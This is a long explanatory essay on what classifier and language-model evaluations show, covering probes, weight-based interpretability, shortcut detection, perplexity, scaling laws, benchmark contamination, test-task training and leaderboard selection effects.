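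These tests help show whether a classifier agrees with competent readers about digits at the edge of a class, where the answer is most informative. They are weaker evidence about what the classifier represents internally. A network might represent the stroke that distinguishes a 5 from a 3 but still confuse the two because it gives that stroke too little weight.

### Learning from a few examples, and drawing new ones

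A child can learn the digits from fewer than 60,000 examples. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compares how well people and programs learn a new character from one image, using handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, most of them unfamiliar to the participants. People saw one image of a character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. They chose wrongly 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for a convolutional network and 3.3 percent for a program that Lake and colleagues designed for the task.

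That program describes a character as a sequence of pen strokes and how they join, so it can also draw new examples. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's did barely better than guessing. It had learned from other alphabets how strokes usually go, and its designers had supplied a large part of the answer by building in the idea that characters consist of strokes.

For ordinary digits, Michael Nielsen trained several classifiers on one, five or ten examples of each digit and scored them on 10,000 others:

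| Classifier | 1 per digit | 5 per digit | 10 per digit | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 41.9% | 69.7% | 75.5% | 97.3% |
| Convolutional network | 56.9% | 76.7% | 86.5% | 99.1% |
| The same, with shifted copies | 55.3% | 84.4% | 92.1% | 99.3% |
| Classifier using features learned from photographs | 51.0% | 72.8% | 83.0% | not reported |

A convolutional network trained on just ten images, one of each digit, gets more than half the answers right. Much of its improvement over the support vector machine comes from shared filters and shifted copies of the images, so human knowledge about images again contributes to the result. Features from a network trained on 1.28 million photographs were meant to imitate the visual experience that people bring to the task, but they helped less than one might expect.

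Nielsen suspects that a child would do even better, but knows of no experiment in which someone unfamiliar with these numerals learned them from a few examples. The results come from exploratory notes and are based on one random choice of examples, and Nielsen warns against treating them as a careful comparison of methods.

The number of examples a classifier needed is only indirect evidence of what it knows. A network that took 60,000 images to learn 3s may recognize them just as well as one that took ten. But a learner that gets a new character right from one example must already have a good way of describing characters, which makes a useful representation more likely.

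Drawing is a harder test than labelling in one respect, because a program has to produce all the features of a 3 to draw one, but can label it using only the features that distinguish it from the other nine digits. A program could still pass by reproducing stored 3s with small changes, so testers also have to compare the drawings with the training images.

### What a probe can find

To get at the claim about representation, researchers have to look at the numbers inside the network. The commonest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the values in one layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a probe of the form

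$$\operatorname{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

to each layer of a digit network, where $h_k$ is the list of values in layer $k$. The network itself stays fixed while $W$ and $b$ train, so the probe measures the layer without altering it. Alain and Bengio compare it to a thermometer. In the trained network, the probes' error rate fell at almost every step from the input to the output.

No layer can contain more information about the digit than the pixels did, but later layers contain it in a form that a simple weighted sum can use. This is one of the four properties Baker and colleagues distinguish. A probe tests for this property, though people sometimes treat its success as evidence of much more.

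Alain and Bengio's own results show why that is a mistake. They also placed probes in the network before training, when its weights were random. The probes' error rate still fell from 8 percent on the pixels to 2 percent on the random features. A probe can read 3s with 98 percent accuracy from a network that has learned nothing about them, because the probe does the learning. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), probes could read an object's colour perfectly from untrained image networks.

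Even in a trained network, a probe can find information that the network's decisions largely ignore. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) concerns networks that mostly classify photographs by texture, for instance calling a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Yet probes of the convolutional layers in one such network identified shape 77.9 percent of the time and texture only 65.6 percent.

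Philosophers and engineers now generally accept that a probe can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probing, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, treats a probe's success as a weaker, correlational finding.

To show use, a researcher has to interfere. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did both on one network that counts black shapes in an image. The network cuts each image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for every patch, plus one extra list that the final answer is read from. Huang and Chang took some of these numbers from a run on one image, put them into a run on another, and watched whether the answer changed. They compared this with what probes could read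 in the same places:

| Place in the network | Can a probe read the count? | Does swapping change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape patches, final layers | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Extra list, middle layers | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Extra list, final layers | Yes | Yes |

A probe in the final layers would have read the count accurately from patches that no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, it would have barely detected the count in activations that did affect the answer. The study covers one network and simple artificial images, but one clear case is enough to show that how well a probe can read information doesn't always match how much the network uses it.

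The same design would suit Harding's account of representation. If a pattern of activity represents "open on the left", then moving it from the network's processing of a 3 into its processing of an 8 should make the network more likely to answer "3". Finding the pattern with a probe gives a reason to try this swap.

### Reading the weights

It is sometimes possible to skip the probe and read what a network computes from its parameters. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained digit networks with an unusual kind of layer, which multiplies two weighted sums together and has no squashing function. The score for a digit can then be written as

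$$s = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where each $v_i$ is a pattern of weights that can be displayed as a picture, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength with which it counts for or against the digit.

For the digit 5, the two strongest patterns in favour respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the lower part. Patterns that count against a 5 include a curve rising at the upper right, where a 5 has its flat stroke. Only a few patterns per digit matter, and dropping the rest lowers accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points. Separately trained networks had similar strongest patterns.

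This is more direct evidence about representation than a probe can give, because the patterns are part of the calculation that produces the label. Pearce and colleagues confirmed the patterns' role by using them to design image changes that altered the network's answers.

The method can also reveal bad rules. In networks trained without added noise, the leading patterns concentrated on certain outlying pixels, and adding noise during training made the patterns look more like digits. The method might well reveal that a network had learned something like the corner rule, which no MNIST test score can do.

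Calling the patterns strokes could be misleading, though, because this fully connected network, like the support vector machine, has no information about which pixels are neighbours. People see strokes because they lay the weights out in a grid. The method also depends on the special layer and on the network being shallow, and LeNet-5 can't be separated into parts as clearly.

### The same picture from different insides

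All tests on images, however varied, share a limit, which *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with two networks that draw a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every point. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from random variations. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent to reproduce the first one's picture, and the two skulls look identical.

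The two networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight may open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. The trained network also draws a symmetrical skull, but its layers are a patchwork with no symmetry until the final output, and changing a weight smears the picture.

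Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal state fractured and entangled, and think the same thing may be common in large networks, where it would make learning or inventing anything new harder. The main evidence in their position paper comes from a few small networks that each draw one picture, and none of them is a classifier. Picbreeder's visitors also selected over many generations for images that varied in interesting ways, which may be why those networks were tidy inside. As evidence about large models, Kumar and colleagues point to odd mistakes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got a similar sum about chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. That suggests it did not use one general method of adding, though the evidence is indirect, and they acknowledge that such signs can fade as models grow.

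The example still shows that, in principle, two systems can behave identically on every possible input and differ in whether they represent a regularity. So even if a classifier labeled every possible 3 as competent readers do, we wouldn't know from its labels whether it represents the regularity. Someone who thinks a concept is an ability will reply that no important question remains. Kumar and colleagues' best answer is that the difference shows up as soon as the network has to change. The effects of altering one weight are some evidence for that.

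### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

People who build medical systems usually ask a narrower question, such as whether the network depends on ink marks or the type of scanner. Probes are a common way to check, but they can raise false alarms. If ink and cancer are correlated in the images used for the check, a probe can partly predict the ink from what the network has computed about the cancer.

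In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) propose considering all the candidate features together. Their method measures how much of the variation in a layer each feature explains after accounting for the other features and the correct label. Where two features overlap, it attributes the overlap to the stronger one. It reports any unexplained variation as a remainder.

They tested ICON on photographs of skin by inserting a microscope-like frame into some of the cancer images. In networks trained on such images, the importance ICON gave the frame rose from about 0 to 43 percent as the frame became more common in training. A network trained without the frame can't rely on it. For that network, ICON put the frame's importance below 1 percent in the last two layers, even when the frame and cancer nearly always occurred together in the images used for checking. The probe's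 estimate of the frame's importance rose to as much as 12 percent.

In a study of brain scans, a network learned to tell binge drinkers from other people with 60 percent accuracy. ICON indicated that the network was mainly detecting sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained it on data where sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The retraining is important because ICON observes the network without interfering with it. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's findings with such tests.

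ICON can miss features that a layer encodes in a complicated way, and it can't discover a shortcut that nobody put on the list. A large remainder is a sign that something may be missing, but it doesn't identify what. For a digit classifier, a builder could list slant, stroke thickness and position, and test whether the last layers depend on them. If the test found no dependence, that would rule out some rival explanations of a good score, but it wouldn't show that the network represents what makes something a 3.

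### What the failures mean

Nguyen, Hosseini and their colleagues tend to interpret their results as signs that networks miss the structure that people see. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) disputed this kind of interpretation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They made slight changes to photographs that caused a network to mislabel them, then trained a new network on the changed photographs with those wrong labels. The training set looked like nonsense to a person, yet the new network did far better than guessing on unchanged photographs. The changes must have contained patterns that correlate with the classes, although people can't see them and small alterations destroy them.

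On this account, a tiny change can fool a network because the network was trained to predict labels and uses every cue that predicts them, not because it learned badly. Tramèr and colleagues found the opposite problem in their rigid networks, which rely on cues that predict the label in MNIST but don't change enough when one digit is altered into another.

Ilyas and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that such failures are not just noise. It also seems to explain why a classifier doesn't read as competent readers do, since many rules predict the labels in a collection and people use only some of them.

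The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends the networks on other grounds, arguing in *Empiricism without magic* (2018) that convolutional networks perform a kind of abstraction that Locke and Hume tried to describe. Layer by layer, the networks turn an image into forms that depend less on irrelevant variation, such as position or angle, which is much of what it takes to get from particular triangles to a general idea of a triangle. The steady fall in Alain and Bengio's probe errors fits this account. The 56 percent accuracy on shifted digits fits it less well, though it could mean only that this network abstracts from a narrower range of variation than people do. In a later article, Buckner asks whether the invisible features are real properties worth studying or artefacts of the way networks process images.

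In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Florian Boge (2023) takes a position between treating networks as mere curve-fitting and crediting them with concepts. He proposes that networks develop stand-ins for concepts, internal structures that sometimes give them the abilities that concepts give people. The evidence on digits fits the word "sometimes", because whatever lets a network read MNIST 3s works like a concept on those images but stops working when the colours are inverted, unless a designer has added the right filters.

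Buckner and Boge may disagree less about what digit networks do than about what counts as a concept. Boge's title alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's face. Boge's more worrying suggestion is that a network could succeed for the opposite reason, because it has a stand-in for some real feature of the data that people have no concept of. Checks built around what people find easy would then count the network's departures from human judgement as mistakes. That is usually right for handwritten digits, because a 3 is whatever competent readers take for one, but it might not be for a tumour or a galaxy.

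## Training and testing models of text

The large models behind chatbots begin as classifiers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, the input is a stretch of text, the label is the piece of text that comes next, and the classes are all the pieces that could come next. These pieces, called tokens, are common words, parts of rarer words, punctuation marks and single characters. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and its successor GPT-4o had about 200,000. For each input, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, just as a digit classifier computes a score for each of the ten digits.

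The fitting step is the same as before. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the loss is the cross-entropy, and gradient descent raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others. A passage of 1,001 tokens supplies 1,000 labelled examples: the second token given the first, the third given the first two, and so on. These examples are not independent, much as twenty digits written by one student are not, so a thousand examples from one recipe contain less information than a thousand from different documents.

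### Perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.2 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 1.39 and 1.61, and their average is 2.0. That is the loss, in units called nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

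$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid \text{all tokens before } x_t)\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens predicted. A loss of 2.0 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, which is what a model would get if it always spread its probability evenly over 7.4 tokens. A digit classifier that gives every digit the same probability has a perplexity of 10, and a text model that does this with 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000.

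*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is equivalent to training a predictor. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so text the model predicts well takes up little space. At a loss of 2.0 nats per token, or about 2.9 bits, 1,000 tokens of English would fit into about 360 bytes instead of roughly 4,000.

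Perplexity depends on the tokenizer as well as the model. Suppose the total loss on a passage is 2,000 nats. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss per token is 2.0 and the perplexity is 7.4. If it splits the same passage into 800 longer tokens, the loss per token is 2.5 and the perplexity is 12.2, although the prediction is equally good. Comparing models fairly requires using the same tokenizer or measuring the loss per character.

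### Labels that come with the text

Someone had to label every digit in MNIST. A model of text learns to predict words that are already in the text, so companies could train on whatever text they found on the internet without paying annotators to label it.

But the label is only what somebody wrote. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, then "Sydney" is the correct label there, and a model that gives "Canberra" a high probability pays for it in loss. Nor is there usually one right continuation. After "I really like", even a perfect predictor's first guess would often be wrong, which is why people seldom quote an error rate for next tokens. If $q$ is the true distribution of the next token and $p$ the model's, the expected loss is

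$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p] = H(q) + D(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term, the entropy of the text, is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second is the extra loss caused by the model's errors. Nobody knows the value of the first term, so a text model with a loss of 2.0 could be close to the best possible predictor or far from it, while a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.1 percent clearly has little room to improve.

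### Text seen about once

LeNet-5 went through its training images 20 times, and its training error kept falling long after its test error had stopped falling. Text models usually have so much training data that they go through most of it only once or a few times. On the first pass, each batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch before the update measures performance on unseen text. The overall gap between training and held-out loss stays small.

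Memorising still happens, because much text on the web is repeated. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web pages. It also reports that over 4 percent of the validation text in standard datasets overlapped with the training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) shows that larger models reproduce more of their training text word for word, and that models are more likely to reproduce a passage the more often it occurs in that text.

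So a model can have a small average gap and still reproduce a few passages almost perfectly. The passages most at risk are the ones people copy, such as a popular set of test questions.

### Settings tuned on small models

A builder can train a digit network 60 times with different settings and keep the best. Builders can't repeat this with a text model whose training occupies a large data centre for months. Instead, they train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and use the curve to choose the settings for a single large run.

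Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the loss that no model could avoid. An existing model called Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. With about the same amount of computing, a model a quarter of the size could train on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tasks.

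This procedure involves little winner's luck because it produces only one full-size model. The risk is in the extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla data in 2024 and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly and that its error margins were far too narrow. Their results still supported the advice to train smaller models on more text, but a builder who trusted the formula's figure of 1.69 would have been misled about how much room for improvement was left.

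Scores on particular tasks are harder to extrapolate than the loss. A multiple-choice score depends on how the probability of the right option compares with those of a few specific wrong ones, which can change erratically as a model grows.

### Rewards for whole answers

After pretraining, builders train the model further so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Much of this is reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole answer, a person or program grades it, and training makes answers with high grades more likely:

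$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[r(q,a)\big],$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ an answer produced by the model with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ the grade. There is no correct next token here. Two solutions to an equation can share hardly a word and both get full marks.

A mistake in the grading program acts like a wrong label, but its effect can grow because a model in reinforcement learning produces its own examples. While a mislabelled 3 stays a single bad example, a bad kind of answer that the grader accepts becomes more common with training, and so receives more undeserved marks.

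This stage also makes held-out loss a less suitable measure of the model. A model trained to give short, polite, correct answers may predict ordinary web text less well than before, without being worse at anything its users want. Builders therefore measure held-out loss on the base model, the version that exists after pretraining.

### Tests that nobody drew from the training text

The MNIST test set is a sample from the same source as the training set. For a text model, the equivalent is text held out from pretraining. But people want to know whether the model can solve an equation, repair a program or summarise a contract, and no one can draw a random sample of "equations to solve" from the training distribution. Tests of these tasks, usually called benchmarks, therefore use questions written for the purpose or collected from examinations and websites.

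Hoeffding's bound still holds if the questions are independent draws from some source, such as school arithmetic problems by a certain group of hired writers, but the guarantee covers only that source. The bound also requires that the test examples had no influence on the model. Testers can no longer ensure this because, as Hardt points out in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, they neither know nor control what text a model has trained on. Networks compared on MNIST have usually trained on the same 60,000 images, but text models have trained on different data, mostly secret, so a better score may come from a better design, more text, or text closer to the test.

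### Fresh arithmetic

Contamination is the simplest form of leakage, in which the training text contains benchmark questions or their answers. Builders look for it by searching for exact matches, which misses reworded and translated copies. Benchmark makers can put a unique string of characters into their files so that builders can filter them out, but this works only if builders look for the string and every copy keeps it. The files of BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, carried such a string, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that parts of the collection got into the training data.

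In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues measured the effect the way Recht and colleagues had for photographs. They started from GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI released in 2021, and hired people to write roughly 1,200 new problems without help from language models. The new set, GSM1k, matched the old one in the number of steps and the size of the answers, and people asked to pick out the new problem from among old ones did hardly better than chance.

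Accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems, and some families of models did worse on them at nearly every size. The strongest models showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 new problems, 1,319 old ones and an accuracy near 80 percent, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about three points. The largest drops are therefore real, but a drop of one or two points could be due to chance. The strongest models' results are also evidence against the explanation that the new problems were simply harder, although a very strong model would lose less from a slight increase in difficulty, as the best photograph classifiers did.

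Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorisation. The relationship was only moderate, and some models with large gaps didn't assign the questions an unusually high probability. Those models may have trained on many similar problems instead. Every model solved a good share of the new problems, so none of the scores came from memory alone.

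Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) followed with *GSM-Symbolic*, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Models generally did worse when only the numbers changed. Memorised answers would cause such a drop, but so could unreliable addition, especially if some of the new numbers are harder to work with.

A more direct check is to give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese models that researchers were using for experiments in reinforcement learning. They gave one Qwen model the first 60 percent of each question from a well-known mathematics benchmark, and it completed more than half of the questions word for word. It completed none of the questions published after its release. A comparable model from Meta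 completed fewer than one in 20 of the older questions.

The contamination explained some odd reports that Qwen improved on the benchmark even when its rewards were random. Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards gave a steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. The contamination had inflated a score and also made a worthless training method look effective.

### Practice for the type of test

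Developers can train a model for a test without using the test's questions. MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, requires knowledge of law, medicine and many other subjects, and the habit of answering with a letter from A to D. Developers who know that buyers look at MMLU scores can add many thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this *Training on the Test Task*, and distinguish it from contamination because the models don't train on the test questions themselves. They compared more than fifty models with public parameters. With the same amount of pretraining compute, models released after November 2023 scored clearly higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones, an apparent sign of better design. The newer models' advantage essentially vanished after every model was given the same extra training on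 practice questions and tested again.

If the newer models had been better at law or arithmetic, they should have stayed ahead after equal practice. So, differences in computing aside, most of their lead on these two benchmarks seems to have come from preparation. Practice also changed a well-known pattern in how accuracy varies with model size. On some benchmarks, small models score no better than guessing, and accuracy rises suddenly at a certain size. After practice, the rise began at much smaller sizes and was more gradual, which suggests that some of the small models had the knowledge but had not learned the format.

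Hardt compares this to choosing between a weaker student who has crammed for a test and a stronger one who hasn't. The first might be a reasonable choice if the model only has to answer multiple-choice questions. But a researcher comparing ways of building models needs to know which is stronger, and can find out by giving both models the same preparation before the test. This requires being able to train the models, so outsiders can't do it with the leading commercial ones.

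Training on the kind of task used in the test was hardly an issue for digit classifiers, because they are meant to be trained on digit images and they all had the same training set.

### Choosing what to submit

Some leaderboards have no fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type anything they like, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The votes become ratings, and a model with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

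$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64 percent of the votes between them. Visitors keep inventing new questions, so contamination from a fixed set of questions is not a threat.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes another way to get a flattering result. Some companies could privately enter several versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publish the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best rating biases it upward, as does reporting the validation score of the model that scored best. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings varied independently by luck, the highest rating would be about two standard deviations too high on average. To show that luck matters, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies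 of one model. The copies' ratings differed by 17 points, with several other models ranked between them.

The Arena's operators disputed how much private testing helps. New votes after release correct a lucky rating, provided the published figure isn't based on the old ones, but they don't remove the advantage of knowing what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. In an experiment, they trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena conversations, and its win rate on Arena-style questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Whether such training counts as cheating or as learning to please users depends on how closely the Arena's visitors resemble the people who will use the model.

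Leaderboards that combine many tasks have a different weakness, because adding models can change the order of those already ranked. Suppose a leaderboard averages ranks over three tasks, and model A beats model B on the first two but loses on the third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join, coming last on the first two tasks but landing between B and A on the third. A's average becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt notes that real multi-task leaderboards have this problem, and that the ranking is more sensitive when the tasks are more varied. The stable rankings that researchers found with ImageNet therefore may not carry over to these leaderboards.

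### Private, dated and newly written tests

Keeping the questions secret helps prevent contamination, but then outsiders can't check them for errors and everybody has to trust the owner. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. When Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems, many readers did not know that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this more fully later, and it kept some problems back from OpenAI.

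A test can also have a public half and a private half. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF* this way, with 10,000 multiple-choice questions of similar difficulty in each half. If a model's public score rises above its private one, the public half has probably leaked into its training data. Kaggle's competitions allow the same comparison. Comparing the scores can detect contamination but not practice on similar questions, which would raise both scores equally.

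Dated tests use questions published after a model's training data end. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects programming problems from competition websites with their publication dates. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems published on the site LeetCode from about September 2023, close to the model's release, which suggests that its training data included earlier ones. The questions don't have to be kept secret, but they soon become too old to test newer models, and one month's problems may be harder than the last month's. Comparing several models on the same months helps, because a harder month should lower all their scores, while the drop caused by contamination comes at a different date for each model. A new problem can still be a reworded old one, and a model that can search the web may find solutions posted after its training ended.

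Newly written tests like GSM1k are expensive, particularly where models are now as good as the people who could write the questions, and they stop being new once published. Some researchers let another model write or grade the questions, but Hardt warns that such judges favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct the judge's grades using a few human judgements. But when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

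Unsolved problems are the only kind of test whose answers cannot have leaked into the training data. But there are too few of them to measure an error rate, and people choose which ones to try and which successes to announce. A solution proves that the model could solve that problem but, unlike a score, doesn't estimate how often it would solve similar ones.

The digit test was so easy to interpret because its training and test examples came from the same agreed source, and none of these remedies provides such a source for text.

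### Held-out loss

For a language model, the closest equivalent of the digit test score is the loss on text kept out of pretraining. It measures the same quantity that pretraining optimizes, but on new examples, and it doesn't require specially formatted questions. In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for its base models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Pachocki proposed that companies use it as a shared measure and base common safety limits partly on it. Private code is a sensible choice because it is much less likely than a public benchmark to be copied widely on the web.

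METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the results for the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and about 14 percent a year after it. The data cover only 13 models, few of them from after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

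The measurement has weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the held-out set is small and that the chart may not account for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenizer change would affect the slow early part of the curve but not the drop in 2026.

Another objection is that newer models train on more code, so their scores may have improved because their training data have become more like the test data, the reverse of distribution shift. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 models with public parameters on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three perplexities rose and fell together across models, which is some evidence against the objection. OpenAI's models may differ, but a model that predicts code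 well usually seems to predict other text well too.

That holds for broad averages but less reliably for single collections. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, object to reporting one perplexity for a mixture of sources, and instead measure models on 546 separate domains of text. An average can improve while the result for one domain gets worse, just as a classifier's overall error rate can fall while its error rate on one digit rises.

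Even if the drop is real, it may not continue at the same rate. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the model released around the break put two years of accumulated research into use at once. If so, the loss fell steeply because OpenAI was catching up, and it should fall more slowly again afterwards. gw treats this as the default explanation, but not as established. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, which would be surprising if the whole effect came from OpenAI catching up.

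### What a lower loss means for abilities

Predicting the next token well is sometimes difficult. The number after the equals sign in a worked solution depends on the calculation, and the next line of a program depends on what the program is for. A model with a much lower loss must be better at some of these difficult predictions, and Raschka finds it striking how well loss still tracks performance in practice.

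But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9. For a user, the model has gone from useless at sums to fairly good. The loss on those tokens falls by $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022 nats, about five weeks' progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026. Slightly better guesses at variable names could produce the same fall, so nobody can tell from the loss alone which of the two happened.

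Later training adds abilities that the base model's loss can't reflect at all. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared OpenAI's losses with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
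|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3, mostly by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. Their losses were practically the same as GPT-4o's, but they scored 15.5 and 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but the third-highest score. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum. The losses of different companies' models also can't be compared directly, because each company uses its own text and units.

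Ivanov estimated how much models improve at a given loss. He used each model's perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public version of the same kind of index. At equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. So roughly half of the progress in this group would not show up in the loss.

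Some of that half may not be ability. The index consists of benchmarks, and practice for benchmarks raises their scores without changing the base model's loss. In Ivanov's analysis, release date stands for everything that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more preparation for tests. Separating the effect of test preparation from the rest would require giving old and new models the same practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, and then comparing models with equal loss again.

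OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but the capability indices show no similar acceleration. Techkoll reports a tentative explanation from three METR researchers, who suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Benchmarks let models write at length, so progress in using that length could have kept scores rising earlier, when the loss hardly moved. If that progress then slowed, it could have hidden the later gains in prediction. If the researchers are right, the acceleration should be easier to find on tests that fix the length of answers.

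## What test results show about the knowledge of text models

The three possible meanings of "it knows what a 3 is" have close counterparts for text. Someone who says a model knows Newton's law of gravity may mean that it answers the usual kinds of questions about gravity, that it applies the law wherever a physicist would, or that it has a representation of the law and uses it. Much of what was true of the digit classifier also applies to text models. A score measures performance only on questions from the same source as the test, training picks up any cue that lowers the loss, and two systems can give the same answers while working differently inside.

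Two differences make it hard to judge text models from the digit classifier alone. The corner rule could survive training because every MNIST image has a blank corner, but a shortcut for predicting text has to work across recipes, court judgments and computer programs. Testers can also ask a text model to define a term, apply it, correct someone else's use of it and explain the correction, instead of just choosing one of ten labels, and then check whether its answers are consistent.

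### Two inferences from prediction

A sceptic could argue that nothing in the procedure required the model to have the concepts it writes about, since pretraining rewarded it for predicting text and the tests scored only its answers. It may have learned only cues that tend to go with right answers, as the network with the coloured digits did.

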